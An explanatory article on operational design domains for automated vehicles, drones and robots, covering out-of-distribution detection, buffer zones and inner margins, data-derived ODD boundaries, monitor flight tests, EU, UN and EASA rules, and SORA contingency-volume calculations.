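# Buffer zones around an autonomous system's operational design domain, and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

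## What an operational design domain is, and what lies around it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. Engineers use the term mainly for road vehicles, but also for ships, trains and farm robots. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineering association SAE International. Under this definition, an ODD includes limits on weather, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent for the system to work. One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only by day.

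ODDs can differ a great deal. ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development, contrasts a low-speed shuttle, whose ODD may be a set of fixed city routes with pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system, whose ODD may be a four-lane divided road in dry weather. Neither domain contains the other. One vehicle can also have several automated features, each with its own ODD. *Narrow frame provides safety*, an introduction from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a parking function that may run without a standby driver only on a fenced campus.

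Almost word for word, the same definition is now EU law in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the approval of fully automated vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was still a draft in early December 2026.

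Developers argue that a system is safe by assembling a safety case, a structured argument supported by documented evidence. According to Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, the ODD underlies many of the assumptions in that argument. Developers derive the safety requirements from the ODD, collect data to represent it, and test the system against it. Outside the ODD, the guarantees no longer hold. A car that passed its tests in light rain may well cope with heavier rain, but nobody has shown that it does. The legal standard is also limited to the ODD. The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations within the ODD.

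Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must therefore drive safely under the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state or hand control back to a human driver. A developer who cannot demonstrate enough safety inside the domain may have to make it smaller. Only systems at level 5, the top of SAE's scale of driving automation, are not restricted to a domain, since they can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

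### Four regions

Many autonomous systems rely on machine learning, in which a model learns a task such as recognising traffic signs from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such a system has one boundary set by its specification and another, less visible one set by what the examples covered. Hodge, Paterson and Habli represent this situation in a diagram of four nested regions.

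The largest region, W, is the world, or everything the system could encounter. It contains C, the ODD, which contains M, the part of the ODD that the training data cover well enough for the model to represent it. M does not fill C, because some conditions are too rare, dangerous or expensive to record. M contains pockets, labelled B in the diagram, where the model makes errors even though the data exist. These errors come from the model's structure or from how its developers trained it.

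For example, suppose a manufacturer builds a traffic sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD but outside M. Another European sign may appear in enough images and still end up in B, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and the model failed to learn that sign.

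The training distribution is the statistical source of the model's examples, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those it produces. An input can be OOD and still be inside the ODD. The rare European sign is OOD, but the car that encounters it is on the right kind of road, in permitted weather, and at a permitted speed.

Region B is harder to classify. Hodge and colleagues also count it as OOD because the model is unreliable there. Under the narrower definition just given, an input in B may be ordinary, and a detector that responds only to unfamiliar inputs would not flag it.

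A vehicle can also leave its ODD while all its inputs remain familiar. The vehicle on the military base gets much the same camera images at 35 mph as at 25 mph, and the road just beyond the fence looks like the road just inside it. Road grip is a more troublesome case. Phil Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that spilled liquids, oil or sand can make a road slippery in dry weather. If the ODD includes a minimum grip, such a road may fall below it while the camera still shows ordinary dry asphalt.

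Engineers can watch for these two kinds of trouble with separate components. An ODD monitor checks measured conditions, such as rain or speed, against the declared boundary, which is the edge of the ODD as specified in plain prose or a formal language. An OOD detector scores how unlike the training data an input is, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues use "OOD detection" to cover both jobs, which is convenient for a survey but obscures a practical difference. An ODD monitor can use a speedometer to catch the vehicle at 35 mph, which an image-based OOD detector would probably miss. No gauge can identify the rare sign, so only the OOD detector might catch it.

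### How unfamiliar inputs arise

Statisticians call it distribution shift when the data in operation stop resembling the training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. If x is the input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer, such as the name of the sign, then p(x), the probability of meeting a given input, changes, while p(y|x), the probability of an answer given that input, does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. A stop sign in the dark is still a stop sign, but the brightness and contrast of the image have values that were rare or missing in training.

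In a semantic shift, the correct answers change. A new class may appear that the model has no label for, such as a sign that a city introduces after the developers collected their images. Hodge and colleagues call this a label shift. In what they call a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answer is different, so p(x) stays the same and p(y|x) changes.

Covariate shift can come from inside the machine as well as from obvious causes such as weather and darkness. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate, and a temperature module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. In all of these cases, the surroundings may be well within the ODD. The temperature fault would also cause an ODD monitor to misread a hot day of 30 °C as 30 °F, just below freezing. A change of task can have a similar effect, since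 a robot that delivers medical supplies in a hospital encounters different data from one that cleans the same hospital.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, uses a simple chart to illustrate what training data leave out. The training data appear as points, with driving on dry days in one cluster and driving on wet days in another. The system is presumed to handle a new point properly if it falls inside a cluster. Point A falls between the clusters and might be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. Because the model has had no such examples, it may arbitrarily treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet. Point B lies far from both clusters and might be a frozen road or a flood, where the training data give the model no basis for any response.

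An ODD that permits dry and wet roads presumably permits damp ones, so point A is inside the ODD and a rain gauge will not detect a problem. Point B is probably outside, if whoever wrote the ODD considered ice and floods.

Koopman calls both of them edge cases. An edge case in this sense is anything that was missing or scarce in training, even if it is common on the street, so it need not be extreme or rare, as the term suggests. Koopman's team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, and so contained few yellow raincoats or work vests.

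The picture is deliberately simple, and it represents unusual combinations of ordinary things poorly. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The pedestrian, pole and sign would each fall inside a cluster if plotted separately, even though their combination is new.

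### Buffer zone and inner margin

So far the declared boundary has been a line with nothing on either side of it. Real conditions drift across such lines, and designers have two ways of allowing for that. Consider a small delivery robot with approval to work in rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour. (The figures are only for illustration.)

A cloudburst can push the rain past the robot's 4-millimetre limit to 5 millimetres while the robot is halfway across a street, so the robot should not become dangerous as soon as the limit is exceeded. Its engineers may therefore build and test it to stay safe up to 6 millimetres. Between 4 and 6, it still avoids people and brakes in time, but it moves very slowly and accepts no new orders. This band is the buffer zone, the range of conditions just outside the declared boundary in which the system must still be safe by design but need not provide full service.

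The inner margin is a band just inside the ODD boundary where the robot already behaves differently, because sensing and reacting take time. Suppose the rain gauge needs two minutes to give a steady reading and the nearest shelter is three minutes away. If the rain is getting heavier and the robot waits for a reading of 4 before it heads for shelter, it will spend several minutes beyond its declared limit. It therefore starts to respond at 3, and the band from 3 to 4 is its inner margin.

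The buffer zone extends the conditions the robot can tolerate, while the inner margin narrows the conditions in which it operates. Engineers have to do extra design and testing for a buffer zone. With an inner margin, customers lose service on every moderately wet afternoon when the robot goes home early. The two also interact, since a robot that remains safe at 5 or 6 can respond a little later. The literature often calls both of them "margin", so a claim that a system has a safety margin may mean that it can endure conditions beyond its specification, or only that it stops operating sooner.

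Buffer zones and inner margins both appear in standards and law under other descriptions. A manufacturer applying for EU approval must explain which design provisions keep the vehicle safe when conditions would exceed the ODD, which amounts to describing a buffer zone. The European Commission also lists "reaching ODD boundaries" among the circumstances that call for a control strategy, such as a lower top speed, and a strategy that takes effect before the boundary creates an inner margin.

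The boundary of an ODD is less sharp in practice than the definition implies. SAE International allows a vehicle to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it brings itself to safety. SAE also describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a digital map, other sensors or the vehicle ahead. When they disappear again for longer, it prompts the person in the car to take over. SAE does not necessarily count brief changes like the first as an exit from the ODD, and it leaves the automated system to determine when they require a response.

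### Alarms and fallbacks

An alarm system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags an input that the autonomous system could have handled, as when the delivery robot stops for a harmless reflection in a puddle. A miss occurs when it fails to flag an input that the autonomous system could not handle, as when the robot drives onto black ice at full speed.

A fallback is the behaviour that takes over when normal operation is no longer justified. In SAE's scheme, a person must be ready to take over on request at level 3, while at levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to carry out the fallback alone. Fallbacks vary with the machine and the place, but the goal is usually a minimal risk condition, a stable state that lowers the risk of an accident when a trip cannot or should not continue. The terms are not quite settled. For example, one table in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal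 to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, a summary of changes to a draft global regulation, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

"Mitigated" is perhaps the more accurate word, because some risk remains. For a car, the minimal risk condition is a standstill, ideally on the hard shoulder, but SAE also accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path, where other traffic may still hit it. An aeroplane cannot stop until it has landed, so its fallback has to keep working until then.

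## How the boundary is written down and recognised in operation

The delivery robot's boundary was a single number, 4 millimetres of rain an hour. A real ODD limits many conditions, and the machine may lack sensors for some of them. Engineers have to write the limits precisely enough for a program to check them. They also have to give the machine a way to determine from imperfect readings whether it is inside the boundary.

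### Lists of permitted values

Engineers usually write an ODD as a list of attributes, each with its permitted values. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) covers such specifications for road vehicles. ASAM's OpenODD format (version 1.0.0, April 2025) stores them as YAML, a text format that people and programs can both read. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ODD's taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. For example, the taxonomy would include a car's speed range, and the ontology would include the fact that the car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed.

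In one example, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) used a drone to stand in for an air taxi, with a machine-learning component on board to detect people on the landing site. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) wrote one list of operating conditions for the aircraft and a stricter one for the detector. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the first an operational domain and keeps the term ODD for the second.

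| Attribute | Aircraft | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit |

The detector's limits are tighter because each condition changes the image. A person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels, speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera shows people from a different angle. Torens and colleagues set these limits using the available training data and their engineering judgement.

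Several published checklists help engineers avoid leaving out an attribute. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, describes three for cars. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, compiled one from more than 50 sources. Another, from the University of Waterloo, covers road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions, down to types of cloud cover. The third, by Koopman and a co-author, adds easily forgotten items such as communication links, social norms among drivers, and how up to date the vehicle's information about the road network is. Hawkins finds the overlap between the lists reassuring, but none guarantees completeness.

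The right level of detail for an ODD is also hard to settle. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes an office robot whose ODD mentions walls and doors. This is too coarse if the robot relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and may not detect a translucent wall, so the ODD should also give the material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

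Every distinction in the domain description multiplies the number of combinations to analyse. Ten attributes with five values each give nearly ten million. Hawkins suggests starting with a coarse description and then checking, entry by entry, whether more detail makes a difference to the vehicle.

### Where a list of ranges fails

If each attribute has its own independent range, the permitted conditions form a rectangle for two attributes, a box for three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for more. The set of conditions a system can actually handle rarely has such a regular shape.

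One reason is that limits interact. SACE gives the example of a vehicle that can drive through fog only if visibility is at least 10 metres, it is daytime, and the speed is below 60 mph. The same vehicle may be perfectly capable of driving at night, or at 70 mph, in clear air. A list that permits fog, darkness and 70 mph separately would therefore also permit all three together. (The figures are only illustrative. A car at 60 mph covers 10 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so a realistic ODD would tie the permitted speed to the visibility.)

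The permitted set may also have holes. Hawkins and colleagues describe a medical system that detects tumours in scans, but only for patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because the training data covered no others. A single range from 40 to 85 would include a 55-year-old patient, for whom nobody has shown that the system works. The developers can easily write two ranges here, but with ten interacting parameters they may not know where the holes are.

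EASA's definition of an ODD allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. To represent this, engineers can replace the box formed by independent ranges with a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, which can cut off a corner such as fast driving in fog. But flat faces fit curved limits badly. Braking distance, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed, so the boundary between safe and unsafe pairs of speed and visibility is a curve.

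Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that describing the boundary with better geometry would not be enough. A written ODD lists things that people notice, such as rain and road layout, whereas a neural network processes arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are hard for people but may not be as hard for the network, which may fail on something that nobody thought to list. In their example, an image model labelled street art on a building as a bus. They would rather probe the trained model to find where it works, then describe that region in terms that safety engineers can use. They say they do not know how feasible this is.

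### A boundary inferred from data

Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, take a less radical approach, keeping familiar parameters such as altitude and speed but deriving the region's shape from recorded data. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues had already characterised an ODD from data in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), using an aircraft's flight envelope as the example. Christensen and colleagues' method adds a guarantee that the same records produce the same boundary regardless of their order, which helps anyone who has to certify the result.

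The method starts with a table of operating conditions. Each record is a point x with one coordinate per parameter, and the engineers label it as inside the ODD or, if they have such examples, as explicitly outside. They first set aside some of the inside records, unchanged, for later use. They then remove near-duplicates from the other inside records by dividing the space into cells as fine as the sensors' resolution and keeping one record per cell. Otherwise, a drone that hovered in one place for an hour would make that place look exceptionally well supported. The remaining records become anchor points.

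Around each anchor the method places a bell-shaped function, or kernel, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σₖ (xₖ − aᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

In this formula, aᵢₖ is the value of parameter k at anchor i, and wᵢₖ is the width of the kernel in that direction. The kernels of all N anchors combine into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

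This is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. A point where two kernels each have a value of 0.5 has an affinity of 0.75, and a third such kernel raises it to 0.875. Several nearby anchors therefore give a point a higher affinity than any one of them would alone.

The widths matter a great deal, since wide kernels would fill in real holes and narrow ones would leave gaps between neighbouring records. Christensen and colleagues calculate them from the spacing of the data:

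wᵢₖ² = m² × ln N × exp(−dᵢₖ / m)

Here m is the median distance between an anchor and its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ is the distance from anchor i to its own nearest neighbour, measured along parameter k. The full version also sets a tiny lower limit on the width. With one parameter and 1,000 anchors, an anchor in a dense cluster has a width of about 2.6 median gaps, enough to bridge the space to its neighbours. An anchor whose nearest neighbour is three median gaps away has a width of about 0.6 median gaps, so an isolated anchor extends the ODD only slightly around itself.

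If there are records from outside the ODD, the method next calculates the affinity at each one. The engineers choose and justify a low ceiling for these affinities, such as 0.01. If any affinity exceeds the ceiling, the method takes the record with the highest affinity, narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until the affinity at every outside record is below the ceiling. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process ends after a finite number of steps.

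In the last step, engineers decide what share of legitimate conditions they are prepared to exclude by mistake, say 10%. The method calculates the affinity of the records they set aside and places the threshold so that about a tenth fall below it. With 999 records, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest affinity. A new point counts as inside the ODD if its affinity is at least as high as the threshold. The chance of wrongly excluding a legitimate record is then at most 10%, provided that future records come from the same source as those set aside.

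Christensen and colleagues first tested the kernel method on artificial shapes whose true boundaries they knew, using 1,000 anchors for each shape. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. They scored each method by dividing the area where the estimated and true regions overlap by the total area the two cover. The kernel method scored 0.86 on two separate discs and 0.78 on a banana shape, while the hull scored 0.49 and 0.34. On a ring, the hull scored very slightly higher, because the hole took up only a sixteenth of the disc and filling it in made little difference to the score. That small error could still be the most important one if the hole stood for a dangerous combination of conditions.

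Two standard statistical methods for estimating data density ranked points slightly more accurately than the kernel method on all the two-dimensional shapes. The main reasons to use the kernel method are therefore that it is repeatable and easy to inspect. On a five-dimensional shape, the kernel method with a fixed threshold of 0.5 let in 86% of the points that should have been outside. The calibrated threshold largely solves this, and kept out at least 93% of outside points in tests on three shapes, including the five-dimensional one.

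The more realistic test used two experimental aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one using vertical manoeuvres and the other horizontal ones. The data supplied 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Other researchers had already specified the ODDs, so Christensen and colleagues could check the results against them. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the ODDs. However, with the threshold set for 10% false exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the inside points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one.

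This does not contradict the 10% guarantee, which applies to conditions like those in the records. The records do not cover large parts of the ODD. An operator who relied on this boundary would rarely fly in unapproved conditions, but would be unable to fly in around half of the approved ones until somebody collected more data.

In a further test, Christensen and colleagues removed a dangerous region from the vertical system's data. In this region, two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining data wrongly included 55% of new points from the region. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers labelled examples from the region as outside the domain.

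The method's main weakness is that it finds where data are dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. If pilots regularly flew in unsafe conditions during the recorded flights, the boundary will include those conditions. Of the four regions that Hodge and colleagues describe, the result is closer to M, the part of the ODD that the data cover, than to C, the ODD itself. Christensen and colleagues therefore present it as one piece of evidence for a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgement. The method also doesn't answer Ryan and McDermid's objection, because people still choose the parameters, and a table of altitudes and speeds would not show a bus-shaped mural.

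Because the affinity declines gradually, a system could create an inner margin by issuing a warning at a value somewhat above the threshold. But affinity has no physical unit, so a pilot cannot tell how many seconds remain from a fall from 0.999 to 0.995 alone.

### Recognising the boundary from sensor readings

Whether the boundary comes from experts or from data, the machine has to recognise it while operating. SACE treats this as a separate task for the safety case. It assumes that perfect recognition is impossible, so developers have to document and justify their approximations.

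Some boundaries are vague. Hawkins and colleagues mention a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the air gets colder, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and it is unclear exactly when the robot leaves its ODD. A system can also cross a boundary unexpectedly. A car that may drive itself only on motorways can end up on a minor road because an accident has closed the lanes ahead, and it has to recognise the diversion as an exit from its ODD.

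Where no sensor measures the relevant condition, developers can use another measurement as a proxy. In SACE's example, a car's ODD sets a maximum intensity of rainfall. The car has no rain gauge, but it has a sensor that controls the automatic windscreen wipers, so its developers treat the point at which the wipers switch to rapid as the edge of the ODD. This is acceptable because the wipers switch at a lower intensity than the ODD permits, so the car responds early. Spray from a lorry could presumably trigger the same response on a dry day, which would interrupt the service without creating a danger. The proxy is acceptable only while the wipers' threshold stays below the ODD's limit. If a later software update made the wipers less sensitive for passengers' comfort, the car might respond too late.

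Developers may also deliberately simplify the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in steady winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h. It uses a single limit of 12 km/h instead of tracking both figures. The difference is an inner margin, and the size such a margin needs to be depends partly on how poor the measurements are.

Sensors have limited accuracy and resolution, and their readings may drift as they age. They also take time to respond, and some supply a reading only when the system polls them, at fixed intervals. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but adds delay. Suppose the delivery robot polls its rain gauge every 30 seconds and averages the last four readings. If the rain jumps from 2 to 6 millimetres an hour, the average rises to 3 at the next reading, then to 4, and passes the limit only at the third reading, when it reaches 5. By then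 the robot has been outside its ODD for between 60 and 90 seconds, even though every individual reading was correct.

Developers following SACE should examine at least four situations: the system approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside, and re-enters the ODD. In each, recognition can come too early or too late, it can be mistaken, and the system can keep its last conclusion for too long or drop it too soon. The same error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. If the robot concludes too early that it is leaving the ODD, it loses a few minutes of work, but if it concludes too early that it has re-entered, it resumes deliveries while the rain is still too heavy.

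Conditions that hover around the boundary can also make a system switch modes repeatedly, a problem Hawkins and colleagues call flip-flopping. With rain at about 4 millimetres an hour and a slightly noisy gauge, the robot might change its mode every few seconds. An autonomous ship in a channel of varying width might repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back, which could be more dangerous than staying in either mode.

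The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the threshold for changing state depends on the current state. A domestic thermostat works this way when it turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. The robot could stop accepting orders when the rain reaches 3 millimetres an hour and resume only when it falls below 2. Fluctuations between 2 and 3 would then not change its state. SACE recommends a bias towards early recognition, so both thresholds should lie inside the declared boundary. Stopping at 4.5 and resuming at 3.5 would prevent frequent switching just as well, but the robot would keep working for a while in rain that its ODD forbids.

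Another option is to treat the system as outside the domain for a minimum period after every exit. Both options reduce service somewhat, because the robot stays under its shelter for a time after conditions become acceptable. Developers then have to show that recognition works in all four situations. Where the boundary is complicated, Hawkins and colleagues expect them to use simulation and analysis as well as tests, since tests can only sample it.

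### A flight test of an ODD monitor

The DLR drone shows what a simple monitor can achieve. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2023) reported that monitoring the ODD could support both performance and safety, and the 2025 article gives fuller results.

The researchers flew a six-rotor drone with a downward-facing camera over two mock landing sites and a group of containers. They used mannequins so that the drone never had to fly over people. An onboard ODD monitor compared altitude, speed, camera angle and position with the detector's permitted ranges. Even altitude had to be calculated, by subtracting the terrain height given on a map from the satellite receiver's height above a mathematical model of the Earth. A separate component checked image properties such as brightness and the number of sharp edges. The software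 treated the detector's output as trustworthy only when both checks passed.

In October 2022 Torens and colleagues completed 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. Some flights deliberately broke the ODD's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres, flying at 15 m/s, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The team then picked 587 images at random and marked by hand the 684 objects that the detector should have found. Across these images, 74% of the detector's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the objects. For the images taken within the ODD, the figures rose to 96% and 87%.

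The written limits clearly separated conditions in which the detector worked well from conditions in which it did not. However, the detector missed 13% of the objects inside its ODD, which is a high rate for a system meant to prevent an air taxi from landing on people. The test also did little to establish the exact position of the boundary. Most of the flights outside the ODD were far outside it, so the results do not show whether the detector becomes unreliable at 50, 60 or 75 metres. Two flights had a planned altitude of exactly 20 metres, the lower limit, where an error of a few centimetres can make a simple range check switch back and forth between "inside" and "outside".

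For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, all within the ODD, but the images were badly blurred. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) barely changed, but the edge measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in the others. This suggests that a simple threshold could have caught the fault, though the separation may be less clear with a thin film of dirt.

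Torens and colleagues had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot. In their design, a warning light alerts the pilot when the system is discarding images, and a counter shows how many it has discarded in the past 30 seconds. The counter helps the pilot distinguish a brief flicker from a lasting exit, which a fully autonomous aircraft would have to do without a pilot.

### What the rules require

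In the EU, an autonomous road vehicle must have a control strategy for when it reaches the boundary. This implies that it must also recognise the boundary, since it could not otherwise apply the strategy.

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving, now numbered 185, is still open to objections. It covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as its effective date. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, applies to systems that do all the driving within a defined ODD. The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that each country must decide whether and how to adopt it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* is meant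 to help manufacturers apply the requirements, including those on ODDs, to particular vehicles.

EASA's guidance for aviation is more explicit. Torens and colleagues quote the relevant objectives from Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI (March 2024). Developers should define the parameters of the ODD and enable the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". They should also write requirements for detecting OOD inputs, and users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it. A monitor that checked only altitude, speed and angle would not meet these objectives, because it would not detect a problem like the tape over the lens in the earlier flight.

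The guidance is still changing. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed a proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June, as a step towards future rules. The proposal, which was open for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). In November 2025 the agency also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. These documents tell developers to monitor the boundary, but developers must still work out how to draw it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) proposed a procedure for defining operational domains and ODDs because EASA had offered no further guidance on how to do so.

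## How wide the margin must be

Conditions may keep worsening while a monitor detects a boundary crossing and the machine responds. The margin must be wide enough to cover that change, so engineers can calculate its width, at least for conditions they can measure.

### The basic rule

Let T be the reading at which a system begins to respond, and L the most severe condition in which it remains safe. When the reading reaches T, the true value may already be higher, because the sensor may read too low by as much as its error, e. The condition may then worsen at the fastest plausible rate, r, while the system detects the change, decides what to do and does it. The true value must not pass L before the response is complete, so the margin must satisfy:

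L − T ≥ e + r × (detection time + decision time + action time)

The delivery robot can serve as an example again, with new figures that are also invented. Rainfall can increase by up to 2 millimetres an hour each minute. The gauge takes one minute to register a change, the decision takes negligible time, and the robot takes two minutes to stop safely. The gauge may be off by up to 1 millimetre an hour. The margin must then be at least 1 + 2 × (1 + 2) = 7 millimetres an hour.

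This is the whole distance from T to L, and the declared boundary can lie anywhere between them. If the boundary is at 4 millimetres an hour, the robot cannot fit the entire margin inside its ODD. If it responds at 3, it has to stay safe up to 10, which gives it an inner margin of 1 and a buffer zone of 6. The robot in the earlier example responded at 3 and was safe up to 6, a total margin of 3. With the new gauge and response times, that would be enough only if the rain never intensified by more than about 0.67 millimetres an hour per minute.

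By the same formula, eliminating the gauge's delay would narrow the robot's margin by 2 millimetres an hour, while eliminating its error would narrow it by 1.

The rate r is the hardest quantity to justify. According to Hawkins and colleagues, margins should allow a system to sense the true boundary "in all reasonable scenarios", and developers have to decide which scenarios are reasonable. For example, a rate taken from hourly rainfall totals would be too low because a five-minute cloudburst barely shows in them.

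Hawkins and colleagues set their drone's working limit for steady wind at 12 km/h instead of 15, a margin of 3 km/h. They do not derive this margin, but the rule shows what it could cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wind sensor may be wrong by 1 km/h and the drone needs 20 seconds to notice a change and land. That leaves 2 km/h for the wind to rise in those 20 seconds, so the margin is sufficient if the steady wind rises by no more than 6 km/h a minute.

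A gust can add more than that in a second or two, before any drone could land. The drone's actual boundary therefore needs its separate allowance for gusts, because the aircraft has to withstand them. When a condition can change faster than the system can respond, an earlier alarm doesn't help much, and safety depends on what the machine can tolerate.

### Four zones around a drone flight

Drone regulation has an unusually complete published method for calculating margins, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft. Operators use it to apply for permission to make flights that are too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category but do not need the full certification of a conventional aircraft. EASA adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) and kept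 its version 2.0 text in force alongside it.

The method divides the surroundings of a flight into zones, each with its own procedure.

| Zone | Where it is | State of the flight | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | The airspace for the planned flight | Normal | The crew follows standard procedures |
| Contingency volume | Around the flight geography | Abnormal, but under control | Contingency procedures: the drone turns back or lands safely |
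| Ground risk buffer | A strip of ground around the area below the contingency volume | Loss of control | Emergency procedures, such as cutting the power, bring the drone down inside the strip |
| Adjacent area | The ground beyond the strip | Loss of control, with the drone flying away | The drone may crash anywhere, so the operator must show in advance that this is unlikely enough |

The flight geography and contingency volume together form the operational volume. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guide *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area* calls the flight geography the "flight volume".

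If the edge of the flight geography is the declared boundary, the contingency volume is a buffer zone, where the drone is still under control but has stopped its normal work. A drone that reaches the ground risk buffer is already crashing, so the protection this buffer gives depends on how many people are on the ground. *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), explains that the most densely populated part of these zones sets the risk class. Even if only the ground risk buffer reaches into a populated area, the whole flight counts as one over a populated area.

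JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* uses the average population density for the adjacent area, assuming that a runaway drone may go in any direction. The area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a top speed of 30 m/s, it extends 5.4 kilometres. JARUS thus accepts that the inner zones will occasionally fail. Its overall target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

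### The contingency volume, term by term

For a multirotor drone, which can stop and hover, the sideways width of the contingency volume is the sum of five terms:

width = positioning error + position-holding error + map error + v × t + v² / (2g × tan φ)

Here v is the drone's speed, t the reaction time, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and φ the angle to which the drone tilts to brake. FOCA allows 3 metres for satellite positioning error, 3 metres for the drone's drift from its intended position, and 1 metre for map errors. Operators may use smaller values if they can support them with evidence.

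The fourth term is the distance the drone covers before anyone reacts. At 10 m/s with a one-second reaction time, this is 10 metres.

The last term is the braking distance. A drone tilted at an angle φ keeps its height if the vertical part of its thrust equals its weight. The horizontal part is then the weight times tan φ, which slows the drone at a constant rate of g × tan φ. The braking distance from speed v is therefore v² / (2 × g × tan φ). At 45 degrees, tan φ is 1, and the braking distance from 10 m/s is 100 / 19.62, or 5.1 metres. This manoeuvre needs thrust of about 1.4 times the drone's weight, and the guidance assumes that the drone can produce at least twice its weight.

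The total is 3 + 3 + 1 + 10 + 5.1 = 22.1 metres. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) works through the same example with the same result.

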